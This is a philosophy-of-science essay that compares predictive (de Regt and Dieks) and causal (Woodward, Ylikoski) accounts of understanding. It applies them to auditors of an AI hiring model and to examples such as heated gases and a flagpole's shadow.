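# Does being able to recognise an AI model's consequences amount to understanding it?

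## The question and what it depends on

People who check AI models for bias, errors or hidden faults often say they need to understand the model as well as score it. Philosophers of science have two different accounts of what such understanding requires, and the choice between them affects what people can conclude from a check.

Two auditors, Ruth and Omar, examine a model that a company uses to score job applicants. Ruth has compared several thousand past applications with their scores, and she can nearly always say whether a new application will score high or low. One pattern she relies on is that graduates of a certain college do well. Omar has altered applications one detail at a time and resubmitted them, and found that the score does not depend on the college. Its graduates do well because the score depends on months of work experience, and the college sends its students on a year's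 placement. Dozens of other details also move the score a little, and Omar's forecasts are worse than Ruth's because he cannot add them all up in his head. But if the college dropped the placement, Ruth's forecasts for its graduates would start to fail, and Omar could have predicted this. Which of them understands the model?

The predictive account comes from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2003), they proposed that a theory is intelligible to scientists who can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. In *Scientific understanding* (2015), de Regt described understanding a phenomenon as the ability to use a theory to predict how the system under study will behave. The crucial condition, in his view, is that the theory is intelligible, not that it is true.

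On causal accounts, understanding an outcome requires knowing what it depends on. Someone who knows this can say what would happen after an intervention, which means setting one factor from outside and leaving its other relations unchanged.

Ruth has predictive recognition, meaning that she can tell, at least roughly, what the model will give in a new case. Omar has causal grasp. But the two accounts have moved closer together since 2003. In *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (2024), Barman, Caron and colleagues, including de Regt, restate the recognition of consequences as an ability to draw counterfactual inferences, which are inferences about how things would have been under different circumstances. They would grade understanding with what-questions (which ask for information), why-questions (which ask for explanations) and "w-questions" (which ask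 what would be different if something else were different). They think someone who can answer w-questions should also be able to answer why-questions, but not necessarily the reverse. Ruth would lose marks on any question that separated the college from the placement, but she would not score zero, because Barman and colleagues treat understanding as a matter of degree.

### Models, explanations and audits

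The AI models discussed here take an input and return an output. Omar and Ruth's model takes an application and returns a score, while a language model takes a text and returns more text. Engineers specify only how the program learns, not the rule that leads from input to output, as Beisbart and Räz (2022) explain in *Philosophy of science at sea*, a review of the philosophical literature. Training then adjusts a large set of internal numbers, called parameters, usually using examples that come with the right answer. Many of the most successful models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron combines the signals it receives and passes on a result.

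Developers can read every parameter of their own network, but Beisbart and Räz point out that this is not enough to understand how it behaves. So many neurons interact that scientists cannot easily match the neurons' activity to anything they recognise in the data.

Researchers have devised several kinds of explanation to help with this. Feature scores rate how much each part of the input counted towards the output. Work experience might count a great deal, for example, and the college not at all. Other explanations are simple rules. Khalili (2023), in *Against the opacity, and for a qualitative understanding, of artificially intelligent technologies*, repeats an example from car insurance in which a driver learns that she would have had the cheapest rate if no more than a tenth of her driving had been at night. A language model can also explain its answer in its own words when a user asks.

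A different sort of account describes the model's internals. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) describes the usual form as a "minimal circuit" story, in which a small set of heads, neurons or features is supposed to carry out a task. Heads are components that carry information between positions in a text. "Features" here are patterns of activity inside the network, not the parts of the input that are given feature scores.

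A distinction that Beisbart and Räz adopt from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton helps to sort these explanations. Post-hoc methods study how a trained model's outputs relate to its inputs and leave open how the model works, while work on transparency tries to find out how it works. Feature scores are post-hoc, and circuit stories are attempts at transparency. A language model's account of itself is harder to classify, because it reads like a description of how the model reached its answer but is also another output, and somebody has to check whether it is true. This is usually called checking its faithfulness, which is how far an explanation matches what actually produces the output.

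Some post-hoc explanations depend on a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the complex one so that people can follow it. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) reports that different surrogates gave different feature scores for the same shopping recommendation system. Error can enter twice, since the surrogate only approximates the system and the feature scores only approximate the surrogate. Someone who dislikes the result of an audit can therefore look for another surrogate that gives a different result.

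An explanation-based audit checks an AI model using explanations of its behaviour, not only its scores or outputs. *Rule of Thumb* includes such an audit of Amazon's recommendation system. Its method explains the system directly, without a surrogate, and revealed signs that the platform promotes products Amazon itself sells over the same products from other merchants. The earlier finding that the platform promotes Amazon's own brands would not have covered this. The method does not require access to the company's system or source code, which outside auditors often lack.

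*XAudit* (Yadav, 2022) describes that position more formally. A data scientist keeps the model confidential. The auditor sends in cases, receives the model's output and an explanation for each, and has to decide which case to send next and when to stop. Yadav found counterfactual explanations, such as the one about night driving, extremely helpful in this setting. Explanations also cut the number of queries considerably in the average case, though not in the worst case.

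*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) reaches a much less hopeful conclusion. In many cases, nobody can audit a model from individual decisions and their explanations alone, so people without access to the model, such as a group of its users, can never guarantee that it deserves trust. This is compatible with Yadav's results, which measure how much explanations speed up an auditor's search, because a faster search may still not provide a guarantee. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* proposes an outside auditor with more access to the model as the remedy, but leaves open what that auditor should then be able to do. The answer depends on what it means to understand a model.

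### What "understanding a model" can mean

De Regt and Dieks wrote about scientists, who work with a theory and the phenomena it covers. Stuart's *Pragmatic Understanding and AI* lists understanding a theory, understanding a phenomenon and understanding why a phenomenon occurs as separate achievements. An AI model can play the role of either the theory or the phenomenon, and much confusion comes from not saying which.

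If the model takes the place of the theory, its outputs are its consequences, and people understand it if they can recognise the characteristic ones without running the computation. Ruth meets this condition about as well as anyone could. She has no idea why the scores come out as they do, but on this reading that doesn't matter, because a physicist can likewise see what a theory implies without a further theory of why it does.

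The model can equally be the phenomenon, the thing whose behaviour needs explaining. De Regt has a separate criterion for understanding phenomena. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and does not contradict itself. The intelligible theory then has to be an account that people have of the model, such as a surrogate, a rule or a description of its circuits, rather than the model itself.

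On this reading, unlike the other, a person may see at a glance everything that a surrogate implies and still be wrong about the model, because the surrogate is wrong about it. The requirement to fit the evidence is supposed to prevent this, but fit comes in degrees and depends on which evidence people have collected. Ruth's pattern about the college, for example, fits every ordinary application she has seen. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews has a related worry about the criterion in general. A just-so story could be intelligible, consistent and in line with the evidence, but the reviewer finds it hard to see why it should give anyone understanding.

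Beisbart and Räz discuss another use of "understanding" that is easily confused with these. Scientists may want to use a model that recognises skin cancer to understand the disease itself. Beisbart and Räz trace to de Regt and Dieks the idea that a poorly understood model cannot help with this. They contrast it with the philosopher Emily Sullivan's view that the real obstacle is not knowing how the model relates to the disease. Whoever is right, an auditor wants to understand the model, so Ruth and Omar are not trying to learn what makes a good employee.

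"Consequences" is ambiguous too. De Regt and Dieks use it to mean what follows from a theory, and the nearest equivalent for a model is its outputs. Khalili applies the same criterion to AI and gives the word a second sense. He thinks developers need a qualitative idea of how the system produces its outputs, whereas people who use it or live with its decisions need to know how its use will affect their plans and lives. His main example is a system that Iran's science ministry announced for recruiting university staff, which was supposed to prevent arbitrary judgements. Khalili argues that applicants should be able to find out what criteria it applies and whether they are fair.

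The two kinds of consequence call for different evidence. Someone could predict every score a hiring model gives without knowing how the scores affect applicants, because that depends on how managers act on them. A trade union might also know that a model is shutting older workers out of a trade without being able to predict any of its scores. But Khalili's own examples are not all of one kind. He says that applicants want to know which parts of their CVs raise or lower their chances. Although that matters to their lives, it is a question about what the output depends on, and Omar is the one who could answer it.

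### Three ways to test a person's understanding

Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's outputs. Researchers usually measure it with and without an explanation, to see whether the explanation helps. The meaning of a good result depends on what they ask the observer to predict.

In an observational test, someone predicts the model's output on ordinary new inputs. Similarly, after watching the house across the road all winter, you may be able to predict whether the heating will be on at seven tomorrow. AI researchers call this kind of test forward simulation. In the version described in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), people receive an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) notes that many explanations directly reveal the output, which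 makes the task trivial.

A changed-input test asks someone to predict how the output changes when a stated part of the input changes. For example, the heating is on this morning with the dial at 21 degrees. Would it be on if your neighbour had set the dial to 16? This is called counterfactual simulation, but the term's meaning has changed. In the 2017 version, people saw an input and its output and had to say what must change to get a different, desired output. In more recent work, as described in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), people see the altered input and predict what the model will do with it. As recently as 2020, *Evaluating Explainable AI* reported no known work that had measured this for a machine-learning model.

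The changed-input test can be harder than predicting ordinary cases because many features vary together in ordinary cases. In the applications Ruth has read, college and work experience go together, so she can use either to predict the score. If only the college is changed, she will expect the score to fall, when in fact it stays the same. The test is harder only if whoever sets it separates such features. An alteration that keeps the college and work experience paired would be another ordinary case for her.

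A failed prediction can also be hard to interpret. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) gives the example of a language model that explains an answer by stating that omnivores can use chopsticks. Readers of this explanation should expect the model to answer "yes" when asked whether pigs can use chopsticks, since pigs are omnivores. But if the model has the wrong information about what pigs eat, it may answer "no" and still be consistent with its explanation. The readers' prediction would then fail because they had correct information about pigs that the model lacked.

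Successful prediction is no easier to interpret than failure. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) mentions a view that simulatability is a special case of faithfulness, in which the judge who predicts the output is a person or a language model. That seems right if a faithful explanation is one that lets a judge predict outputs. But the same paper defines faithfulness as a match with the process inside the model, and under that definition people might predict well from an explanation that describes a different process.

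An internal-intervention test examines that process by having someone predict how the output changes when a stated part of the model's inner working changes. For the neighbour's heating, they might predict whether it would still come on at seven if a plumber disconnected the timer inside the boiler. For a neural network, the experimenter might switch off a few heads. If a circuit story is right that those heads carry out a task, the network should get worse at the task without them, and the experimenter can check whether it does. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* warns that circuit stories can mislead when key checks of their validity are missing. It offers a tool in which a language model reads a written explanation and looks for evidence on each item of a checklist. The tool can find that a check is missing, but it cannot carry one out on the network because it examines only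 the write-up.

Omar might do badly on this last test. He knows which parts of an application affect the score, but he learned this only by changing applications, so he could not say what would happen if an engineer removed a layer of the network.

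## A heated gas: De Regt and Dieks's criterion

De Regt and Dieks illustrate their criterion with a gas in a sealed container. They use the kinetic theory of gases, which describes a gas as a huge number of molecules moving in all directions. Each molecule that hits a wall of the container gives it a small push, and the pressure of the gas is the sum of these pushes. Suppose the container is rigid and someone heats it. The molecules then move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure rises.

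Chemistry students learn the same argument. The University of Calgary's *Pressure and Temperature* explains that heating a gas raises its pressure because the collisions become more forceful and more frequent. It adds that if the container can expand, the extra collisions push its walls outwards, which is why the air in a hot-air balloon expands when it heats up.

The argument so far involves no equations and shows only that the pressure rises, not by how much. Suppose the gas is heated from 20 to 80 degrees Celsius. Its absolute temperature then rises from 293 to 353 kelvin, or by about a fifth. The typical speed of the molecules grows with the square root of absolute temperature, so it rises by about 10 per cent. The molecules therefore hit the walls about 10 per cent harder and about 10 per cent more often, which raises the pressure by about a fifth. An engineer needs this calculation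 to know whether the container will burst, but she can see without it that heating the container is a risk.

### The two criteria

Critics usually discuss the wording in de Regt's 2017 book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*. Lawler's review of the book, *Understanding, explanation, and intelligibility*, sets out this version of the criterion. A theory, in one or more of its representations, is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise the theory's "qualitatively characteristic consequences" without performing exact calculations.

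In the gas example, the qualitatively characteristic consequence is that the pressure rises, not that it rises by a fifth. "Representations" matter because people can write the kinetic theory as equations or picture it as a swarm of tiny balls, and being able to reason with one of these is enough. The context includes the scientists' training.

This is a criterion for intelligibility, which de Regt defines more broadly as the value that scientists attach to the qualities that make a theory easier for them to use. Lawler lists the main qualities as visualisability, appeal to causes and unification (bringing many phenomena under the same few principles), with simplicity and continuity among the others. De Regt calls his criterion CIT1, which leaves room for others, but he offers none.

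The second criterion, for understanding phenomena, requires an explanation that is based on an intelligible theory and conforms to the "basic epistemic values" of empirical adequacy and internal consistency. Here the phenomenon is the rise in pressure, the theory is the kinetic theory, and the explanation is the series of steps linking the heat to the pressure on the walls. De Regt distinguishes understanding a theory, which, as Höhl explains in *Scientific Understanding*, means being able to use it, from understanding a phenomenon, which means having an adequate explanation of it. De Regt thinks understanding a phenomenon requires understanding a theory, because scientists who cannot use a theory cannot construct an explanation from it.

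But the first is possible without the second. Around 1800, many chemists thought of heat as a weightless fluid called caloric, which made the particles of a gas repel each other. On this theory, heating a gas adds caloric, so the particles repel each other more strongly and the pressure rises. The chemists could see this as easily as a modern physicist can from the kinetic theory, so caloric theory was intelligible to them. Other phenomena were harder to explain. Friction, for example, produces heat for as long as the rubbing lasts, which is hard to account for if a piece of metal contains a limited amount of caloric.

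The second criterion does not settle whether these chemists understood why the pressure rose. De Regt requires every explanation to be empirically adequate to some degree, but he calls adequacy a value because scientists may rank and apply it differently in different cases. One could say that the caloric explanation was adequate for the gas, or that the theory's failure to explain heating by friction counted against it in every case, including this one.

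This looseness adds to the worry about just-so stories that the philosopher Kareem Khalifa raised in his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. An explanation made up to fit one case will fit that case, and it is harder to exclude if adequacy is a matter of judgement. De Regt partly answers this worry in discussing intelligent design, the view that living things are the work of a designer. He says it is not an intelligible theory, because nobody can use its principles to construct specific explanations that fit concrete phenomena. The same reasoning would exclude a story that fits one heated container and has no implications for the balloon. But de Regt also accepts psychology and sociology, whose theoretical principles he describes as only loosely circumscribed. Khalifa doubts that these principles are any better at producing good explanations than those of intelligent design.

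Khalifa also asks what it means for an explanation to be "based on" a theory. This is easy to answer in the gas example, where every step follows from the kinetic theory. But De Regt does not require derivation, and Khalifa points out that merely associating the explanation with the theory cannot be enough. According to Höhl, De Regt counts as a theory any collection of principles that guides observation, experiment or model building, even if nobody has written it down. This definition reasonably answers the objection that some sciences have no explicit theories, but it does not help with Khalifa's question. It may even make the question harder, because it is more difficult to tell whether an explanation is based on vague principles.

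One of Lawler's criticisms is that De Regt in places presents the first criterion as a test of whether a theory is intelligible, when its "if" states only a sufficient condition. Someone who cannot recognise a theory's consequences may still find it intelligible in some other way. So Omar's poor forecasts of applicants' scores do not show that the hiring model is unintelligible to him.

Lawler gives more weight to the point that recognising consequences seems to be a manifestation of intelligibility, not a condition for it. On this view, the physicist can see that the pressure will rise because she is able to use the kinetic theory, much as someone can run upstairs because she is fit. If recognition is a sufficient condition for intelligibility, a good performance proves that the theory is intelligible to her. If it is a sign of intelligibility, it can mislead, and it makes sense to ask what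 else could have produced it.

Lawler also objects that the second criterion requires only that an explanation exist, not that anyone has grasped it. An explanation sitting unread in a file would seem to satisfy it. Yet de Regt himself insists that understanding always involves a person. In *Focusing on Scientific Understanding*, de Regt, Leonelli and Eigner say that a theory can explain a phenomenon whether or not anyone is around, but only a person can use the theory to understand the phenomenon.

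### The feeling of understanding

Following the steps from the heat to the pressure is satisfying, but some philosophers distrust that satisfaction. In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002), J. D. Trout argued that the "aha" feeling comes from known psychological biases and is not a reliable guide to truth. Bad explanations can produce it, and good ones can fail to. In *Understanding Physics* (2021), Hubert summarises the historical argument that scientists have repeatedly felt they understood something when their explanation was wrong, and could not tell from the feeling that it was. The caloric chemists fit this description.

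De Regt replied in 2004 by separating the feeling of understanding from understanding itself. He agrees that the feeling doesn't show that anyone has understood. He judges understanding by whether people have the skill to use the theory, which others can check. For example, you can ask the physicist what will happen if the container's volume doubles. If she understands the kinetic theory, she will say that the molecules have further to travel between hits, so the pressure will be lower. The philosopher Michael Scriven had similarly remarked in 1962 that understanding can be tested as objectively as knowledge can, and that examinations do test it.

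Trout returned to the dispute in 2005. Höhl credits de Regt's distinction with making understanding a respectable topic in the philosophy of science, but philosophers still disagree about the feeling of understanding. According to de Regt and colleagues, Petri Ylikoski thinks the feeling does harm and sees peer review as one of science's defences against it. Peter Lipton and Stephen Grimm think it can be a useful guide, though Grimm thinks it is reliable only when a person's background beliefs are accurate. People tend to feel that they understand something when it fits what they already believe.

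De Regt's reply seems right about the feeling of understanding. But the chemists would have passed his check too, because they had a skill and could have correctly answered a whole series of questions about heated gases. Trout's deeper claim is that genuine understanding depends on an explanation that is at least approximately correct, and a test of skill with a theory doesn't show whether the explanation meets that standard. De Regt accepts this consequence, because he thinks the theory must be intelligible but need not be true. So he and Trout still disagree about whether understanding requires truth, even if they agree that the feeling proves nothing.

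### Skill and context

There is no set of rules for getting from the kinetic theory to the rise in pressure, so the physicist has to judge what she can leave out. She ignores the many collisions between molecules, for instance, because they don't affect whether the pressure rises or falls. De Regt thinks that using a theory always takes this kind of judgement, which scientists can rarely spell out in full. In Höhl's account of his view, they acquire it as people acquire other reliable intuitions, by practising in an environment stable enough for them to learn its regularities.

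A theory can be intelligible to some scientists and not to others, because they have practised different things. De Regt and colleagues give examples from physics. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin tested whether physicists understood a subject by asking if they could make a mechanical model of it. Quantum theory later ruled this out as a general test. In 1926, physicists in Copenhagen and Göttingen thought they could understand atoms with matrix mechanics, a new and very abstract theory, but most other physicists disagreed. Erwin Schrödinger complained that nobody could visualise it, and held that we cannot understand what we cannot grasp in space and time. Werner Heisenberg thought that theories nobody can visualise could also provide understanding. On a contextual account, both sides could be right about what was intelligible to them.

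De Regt and Dieks also use an example from weather forecasting. Forecasters rely on computer simulations that calculate the state of the atmosphere step by step from the equations of physics. A simulation can predict that a storm will form without giving the forecaster any idea why. Meteorologists therefore also reason with a quantity called potential vorticity, an approach they call "PV thinking".

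In its simplest form, the potential vorticity of a body of air is the product of its absolute vorticity and its static stability. Absolute vorticity is how fast the air spins, including the spin it has from the Earth's rotation, and static stability is how strongly its layers resist vertical mixing. The product stays constant as long as the air neither gains nor loses heat and friction is negligible. CIRA's *Potential Vorticity* applies this to a column of air between an upper and a lower surface, each with a fixed potential temperature (the temperature the air would have at a standard pressure). If the column stretches, the same difference in potential temperature extends over a greater depth, so the stability falls and the spin must increase to keep the product constant. If the column doubles in depth, the stability roughly halves and the spin roughly doubles.

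A forecaster who has learned this can expect air flowing down the far side of a mountain range to start spinning faster, because the column deepens there. The computer uses the same physics, so the gain in understanding lies in what the forecaster can do with it.

It is less clear that PV thinking gives her a grasp of causes. Spin increases as stability decreases, and vice versa, but this relation alone does not show which change caused the other or what stretched the column. In the mountain example, she learns this by seeing that the ground falls away, not from the relation. But in the gas example, each step from the heat to the pressure is already a cause of the next.

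Sometimes a theory is too difficult for anyone to see its consequences directly, so scientists reason with a simpler model. De Regt and Dieks's example is quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds quarks together to form protons and neutrons. Hartmann explains in *Models and Stories in Hadron Physics* that this theory is extremely hard to apply at the energies relevant to protons and neutrons. Physicists therefore use highly idealised models. One of them, the MIT bag model, isolates a single feature of the theory, that quarks never appear alone, and ignores much of the rest.

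The bag model treats a proton as an elastic bag with quarks inside. HyperPhysics' *Bag Model of Quark Confinement* describes the quarks as moving freely within the bag, which stretches and resists if you try to pull one out. Pulling a quark takes about one gigaelectronvolt of energy for every fermi of distance. A fermi is slightly more than the radius of a proton, and a gigaelectronvolt is slightly more than the energy in a proton's mass. Long before the quark is free, there is enough energy to create a new quark and an antiquark. These combine with the quarks already there, and you end up with particles called mesons instead of a quark on its own. Anyone who has stretched a rubber band until it snapped can follow this, because the break leaves two pieces with two ends each instead of a single loose end.

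The bag in the bag model does not exist, but de Regt says that his account allows scientists to gain understanding from idealised and even fictional models. However, people easily recognise only the bag model's consequences, and they need separate evidence that quantum chromodynamics has the same ones. Similarly, an auditor who uses a surrogate model needs separate evidence that the AI model it stands in for has the same consequences.

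The historian and philosopher Steffen Ducheyne objected in 2009 that de Regt and Dieks make intelligibility depend too heavily on how well a theory suits the scientist. His example is Christiaan Huygens's response to Isaac Newton's theory of gravity. Huygens thought that a proper explanation of gravity had to involve matter pushing on matter, and he found it absurd that bodies could attract each other across empty space. Yet he could follow Newton's reasoning, in outline and in mathematical detail, and he accepted that the pull towards the Sun weakens with the square of the distance. Ducheyne concluded that scientists can understand each other's theories even when they disagree about what counts as an explanation.

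The criterion can accommodate Huygens if we read it literally. He could tell what would follow from Newton's theory, so it was intelligible to him, and he objected to accepting it as the final explanation of gravity. But De Regt defines intelligibility as a value that scientists attach to certain qualities of a theory, and Huygens attached very little value to attraction at a distance. If the theory was still intelligible to him, then being able to use a theory is more separate from valuing the qualities that make it usable than the definition suggests.

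### The gas law and the oracle

Someone who has never heard of molecules can also predict that the pressure in the container will rise. They can do this without exact calculation if they know the gas law, which is that the pressure of a gas at a fixed volume is proportional to its absolute temperature. By de Regt and Dieks's criterion, the gas law is as intelligible to this person as the kinetic theory is to the physicist.

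Hubert therefore thinks an account like de Regt's leaves something out. He distinguishes understanding what a thing is made of, understanding why something happens, and understanding how the behaviour of the parts makes it happen. The third, he says, combines the other two and is the deepest. He quotes the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who compared it to taking an old watch apart and putting it back together, seeing what each piece does. The person with the gas law hasn't seen how the parts of the gas produce its behaviour.

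De Regt can reply that mechanisms are one tool among several. His historical studies are meant to show that mechanisms helped physicists in some periods, such as Kelvin's, but not in others, such as Heisenberg's. Hubert does not deny that people can understand why something happens without knowing what it is made of, but he thinks this understanding is shallower.

The difference matters in practice, however. If you compress a gas far enough, the simple law stops being accurate. The physicist can see why, because the molecules take up room and attract one another, and both effects matter more when the molecules are close together. The person who has only the law can't tell from it when it will fail, and Ruth is in the same position with her pattern about the college.

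De Regt and Dieks imagined a much more extreme case of prediction without insight, an oracle whose predictions always come true. They deny that it would give us scientific understanding, because we could not see how it arrived at its predictions. They think a scientific theory should let us see how it leads to its predictions.

This can be reconciled with de Regt's 2015 claim that understanding a phenomenon consists in the ability to use a theory to generate predictions. The oracle doesn't help, presumably because the people who consult it generate nothing themselves. They ask a question and receive an answer, and they have no theory to use. According to Höhl, de Regt also holds that scientists who lack an intelligible theory cannot really predict and are merely guessing.

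That deals with a person who asks the oracle a question and writes down its reply. But suppose she has consulted it for twenty years and has become good at anticipating its answers. She can say roughly what it will predict without calculating, but she still has no idea how it arrives at its predictions. If the oracle counts as a theory, she meets the criterion as worded, and the oracle is intelligible to her. De Regt and Dieks surely did not want this result.

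De Regt and Dieks could avoid it by denying that the oracle is a theory. De Regt thinks of a theory as a collection of principles, and the woman has found only patterns in the answers. But then the criterion would not apply directly to a hiring model either, at least until someone had found principles in it, and Ruth's forecasts would not show whether the model was intelligible.

Alternatively, they could require people to recognise the consequences by using some idea of how the theory works. Höhl describes de Regt as holding roughly that scientists who understand a theory must have some idea of how it functions or produces its outputs. The counterfactual version of the criterion in de Regt's later work with Barman also leans toward this requirement. Ruth would fail this requirement because she cannot say how the model arrives at a score. This reading fits the oracle example best, but it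 is stricter than the criterion de Regt and Dieks wrote down and brings them much closer to the causal accounts.

Ruth meets the criterion as published, and de Regt seems willing to accept the consequences. Lawler points out that the criterion commits him to saying that citing a correlation can provide understanding, a claim he could avoid by treating recognition as only a sign of intelligibility. De Regt is also willing to say that, in some contexts, the length of a flagpole's shadow explains the pole's height.

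## A flagpole and its shadow: the causal account

The flagpole that de Regt discusses stands on level ground. Suppose the sun is 31 degrees above the horizon and the pole's shadow is 20 metres long. Light travels in straight lines, so the pole, its shadow and the ray that grazes the top of the pole form a right-angled triangle. The pole's height is therefore the shadow's length times the tangent of the sun's angle. The tangent of 31 degrees is about 0.6, so the pole is about 12 metres high. Someone who already knew the height could just as easily work out the shadow's length by dividing 12 by 0.6.

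The same triangle and the same law let us calculate the shadow's length from the pole's height or the height from the shadow, but only the first calculation seems to explain anything. The shadow is 20 metres long because the pole is 12 metres high, but whoever built the pole decided its height. The example, from the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger, became a standard objection to the theory of explanation that Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published in 1948.

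### Explaining as showing what to expect

Hempel and Oppenheim held that a scientific explanation is a valid argument whose conclusion describes what needs explaining. Its premises must be true, and at least one must be a law of nature that the argument needs. Hempel thought such an argument gives understanding because it shows that the event "was to be expected" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*).

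On this view, explanation and prediction have the same form. An astronomer can deduce an eclipse from the laws of motion and the earlier positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon. Her deduction is a prediction if she makes it before the eclipse and an explanation if she makes it afterwards. Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, notes that Hempel later separated the claim that every explanation could have served as a prediction from the claim that every prediction could serve as an explanation. "Prediction" here covers any inference from the known to the unknown, including working out the height of a pole that is already standing.

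If explanations are deductions, the claim that they could have been predictions is hard to fault, because it means only that the conclusion follows from the premises. The claim is harder to defend when chance is involved. Michael Scriven's example was paresis, a late form of syphilis that develops only in people whose syphilis has gone untreated. Untreated syphilis explains why a patient has paresis. But only about a quarter of untreated patients develop it, so a doctor who knew about the syphilis in advance should have predicted that this patient would not.

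The flagpole counts against the claim that predictions could serve as explanations. Calculating its height from its shadow meets all of Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions, so by their account the shadow should explain the height. Salmon lists similar cases. A sharp fall in a barometer's reading lets people predict a storm but doesn't explain it. Long before Newton, sailors could predict the tides from the position and phase of the moon without knowing why the two were connected. Hempel still regarded this half of his view as an open question in 1965.

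Requiring an explanation to cite something earlier than what it explains would do little to repair the theory. It would rule out explaining an eclipse by where the Moon was the following week, which Hempel's conditions allow. Hempel considered the requirement and declined to add it. But the pole has its height at the same time as the shadow has its length, so timing doesn't settle which explains the other. The barometer falls before the storm arrives, so the requirement would still allow its fall to explain the storm.

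Bromberger's own repair, from 1966, used laws with an "unless" in them. His example was a pendulum. A law relates its length to its period (the time it takes to swing back and forth), so each follows from the other. A pendulum does not have a certain period unless it has a certain length, but it can have that length while hanging still. Bromberger concluded that the length explains the period and not the reverse. Paul Teller later showed that the proposal fails even for the cases Bromberger designed it for. Salmon still credits Bromberger with seeing that an explanation has to cite something that makes a difference to the outcome.

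### Changing one thing

Salmon argued that the flagpole causes the shadow, not the other way round. His argument is only as good as the account of causation behind it, and he tried more than one. He began with statistics, counting a factor as explanatory if it changes the probability of the outcome. But different causal arrangements can produce the same statistics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three things that can have the same statistical relations whether the second causes both of the others or the first causes the second, which then causes the third.

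Salmon then asked whether physical processes can carry a mark. A scuff on a baseball travels with the ball, but if you hold a stick at the roadside so that it distorts the shadow of a passing car, the distortion doesn't travel with the shadow. He therefore called a moving shadow a pseudo-process.

James Woodward looked instead at what happens when something is changed from outside. *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (Woodward 1997) gives three conditions that such a change, called an intervention, must meet to show whether one variable causes another. For example, suppose a groundskeeper wants to find out whether the shadow's length affects the pole's height, and stands a three-metre board upright at the tip of the shadow. The board's own shadow adds 5 metres, so the whole shadow is now 25 metres long.

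Woodward requires that the change in the shadow be entirely due to the board. The board may also affect the pole's height only through the shadow. The groundskeeper would break this condition if he lengthened the shadow by bolting three metres of pipe to the top of the pole, since that changes the height directly. Finally, the board must not be correlated with other causes of the pole's height, as it would be if he put boards only beside poles the council had just extended.

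With the board in place, the shadow is 25 metres long and the pole is still 12 metres high. If he takes the board away and cuts the pole down to 9 metres, the shadow shrinks to 15 metres. The height therefore affects the shadow, but not the other way round.

He could not have learned this from the formula alone. If he puts in a shadow of 25 metres, it gives a pole of 15 metres. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* makes the same point about calculations over time. If intervening meant only putting in a value and working out what follows, we could calculate backwards from a changed present to a changed past, but nobody thinks this shows that the present causes the past. Ordinary observation would not have revealed the problem either. When the sun sinks to about 17 degrees, the tangent falls to 0.3 and the shadow grows to 40 metres, and the formula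 still gives a pole of 12 metres. Someone could measure poles this way for years without an error, provided nobody interfered with the shadows.

Woodward's interventions need not involve people. A gale that snaps off the top of the pole would do as well as a saw. His definition uses causal language, so it cannot explain causation in non-causal terms, and Woodward accepts this. But it isn't uselessly circular, because although the groundskeeper has to know that boards do not stretch poles, he doesn't have to know beforehand whether shadows do.

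For Woodward, an explanation answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The height of the pole explains the length of the shadow because it helps to answer a range of these questions. For example, if the sun had been at 45 degrees, the shadow would have been 12 metres long. The answers also show which factors do not matter, such as the colour of the pole. Woodward's account can therefore handle another of Salmon's examples, in which a man takes his wife's contraceptive pills and does not become pregnant. Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions allow the pills to explain this, since no man who takes them becomes pregnant. Woodward's conditions do not, because the man would not have become pregnant without the pills either.

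An explanation has to rely on a relation that still holds under at least some interventions, though the relation need not be a law of nature. Woodward calls this invariance. It may be true that all the coins in his pocket are dimes, he says, but this relation is not invariant, because putting another kind of coin in the pocket will not turn it into a dime.

Invariance comes in degrees. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) argue in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* that explanations are deeper when they use relations that hold under a wider range of interventions. One of their examples is the van der Waals equation, which holds over a wider range than the simple gas law because it corrects for the size and attraction of the molecules.

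Deeper explanations do not always give better forecasts. A crude formula that relates a plant's height to water and fertiliser might predict the height more accurately than a theory of how plants grow, because the theory leaves out local details. So Ruth's better forecasts of applicants' scores do not show that she has a better explanation of them than Omar has.

### What a person who understands can do

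Woodward's theory is about explanations, but understanding is something people have. Petri Ylikoski connected the two in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009). He agrees with Ludwig Wittgenstein that understanding is an ability, not a sensation or a state of mind. The ability rests on knowing what depends on what, and it lets people draw many correct inferences. Someone who understands the shadow can say how it would change if the pole were shorter or the sun higher.

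In *Dissecting explanatory power*, Ylikoski and Kuorikoski (2010) apply this to the quality of explanations. They judge an explanation by the range of what-if questions it answers and by how much those questions matter, in theory or in practice. They also value precision, factual accuracy and cognitive salience. Cognitive salience is roughly how easily people can reason with the explanation, which is close to what de Regt means by intelligibility. The main difference is that Ylikoski and Kuorikoski require the inferences to be correct.

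The causal account is still compatible with simplified models. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski (2015), in *External representations and scientific understanding*, argue that a model with false assumptions can still give a true explanation. For instance, physicists could use the bag model to work out correctly what would happen if something pulled on a quark.

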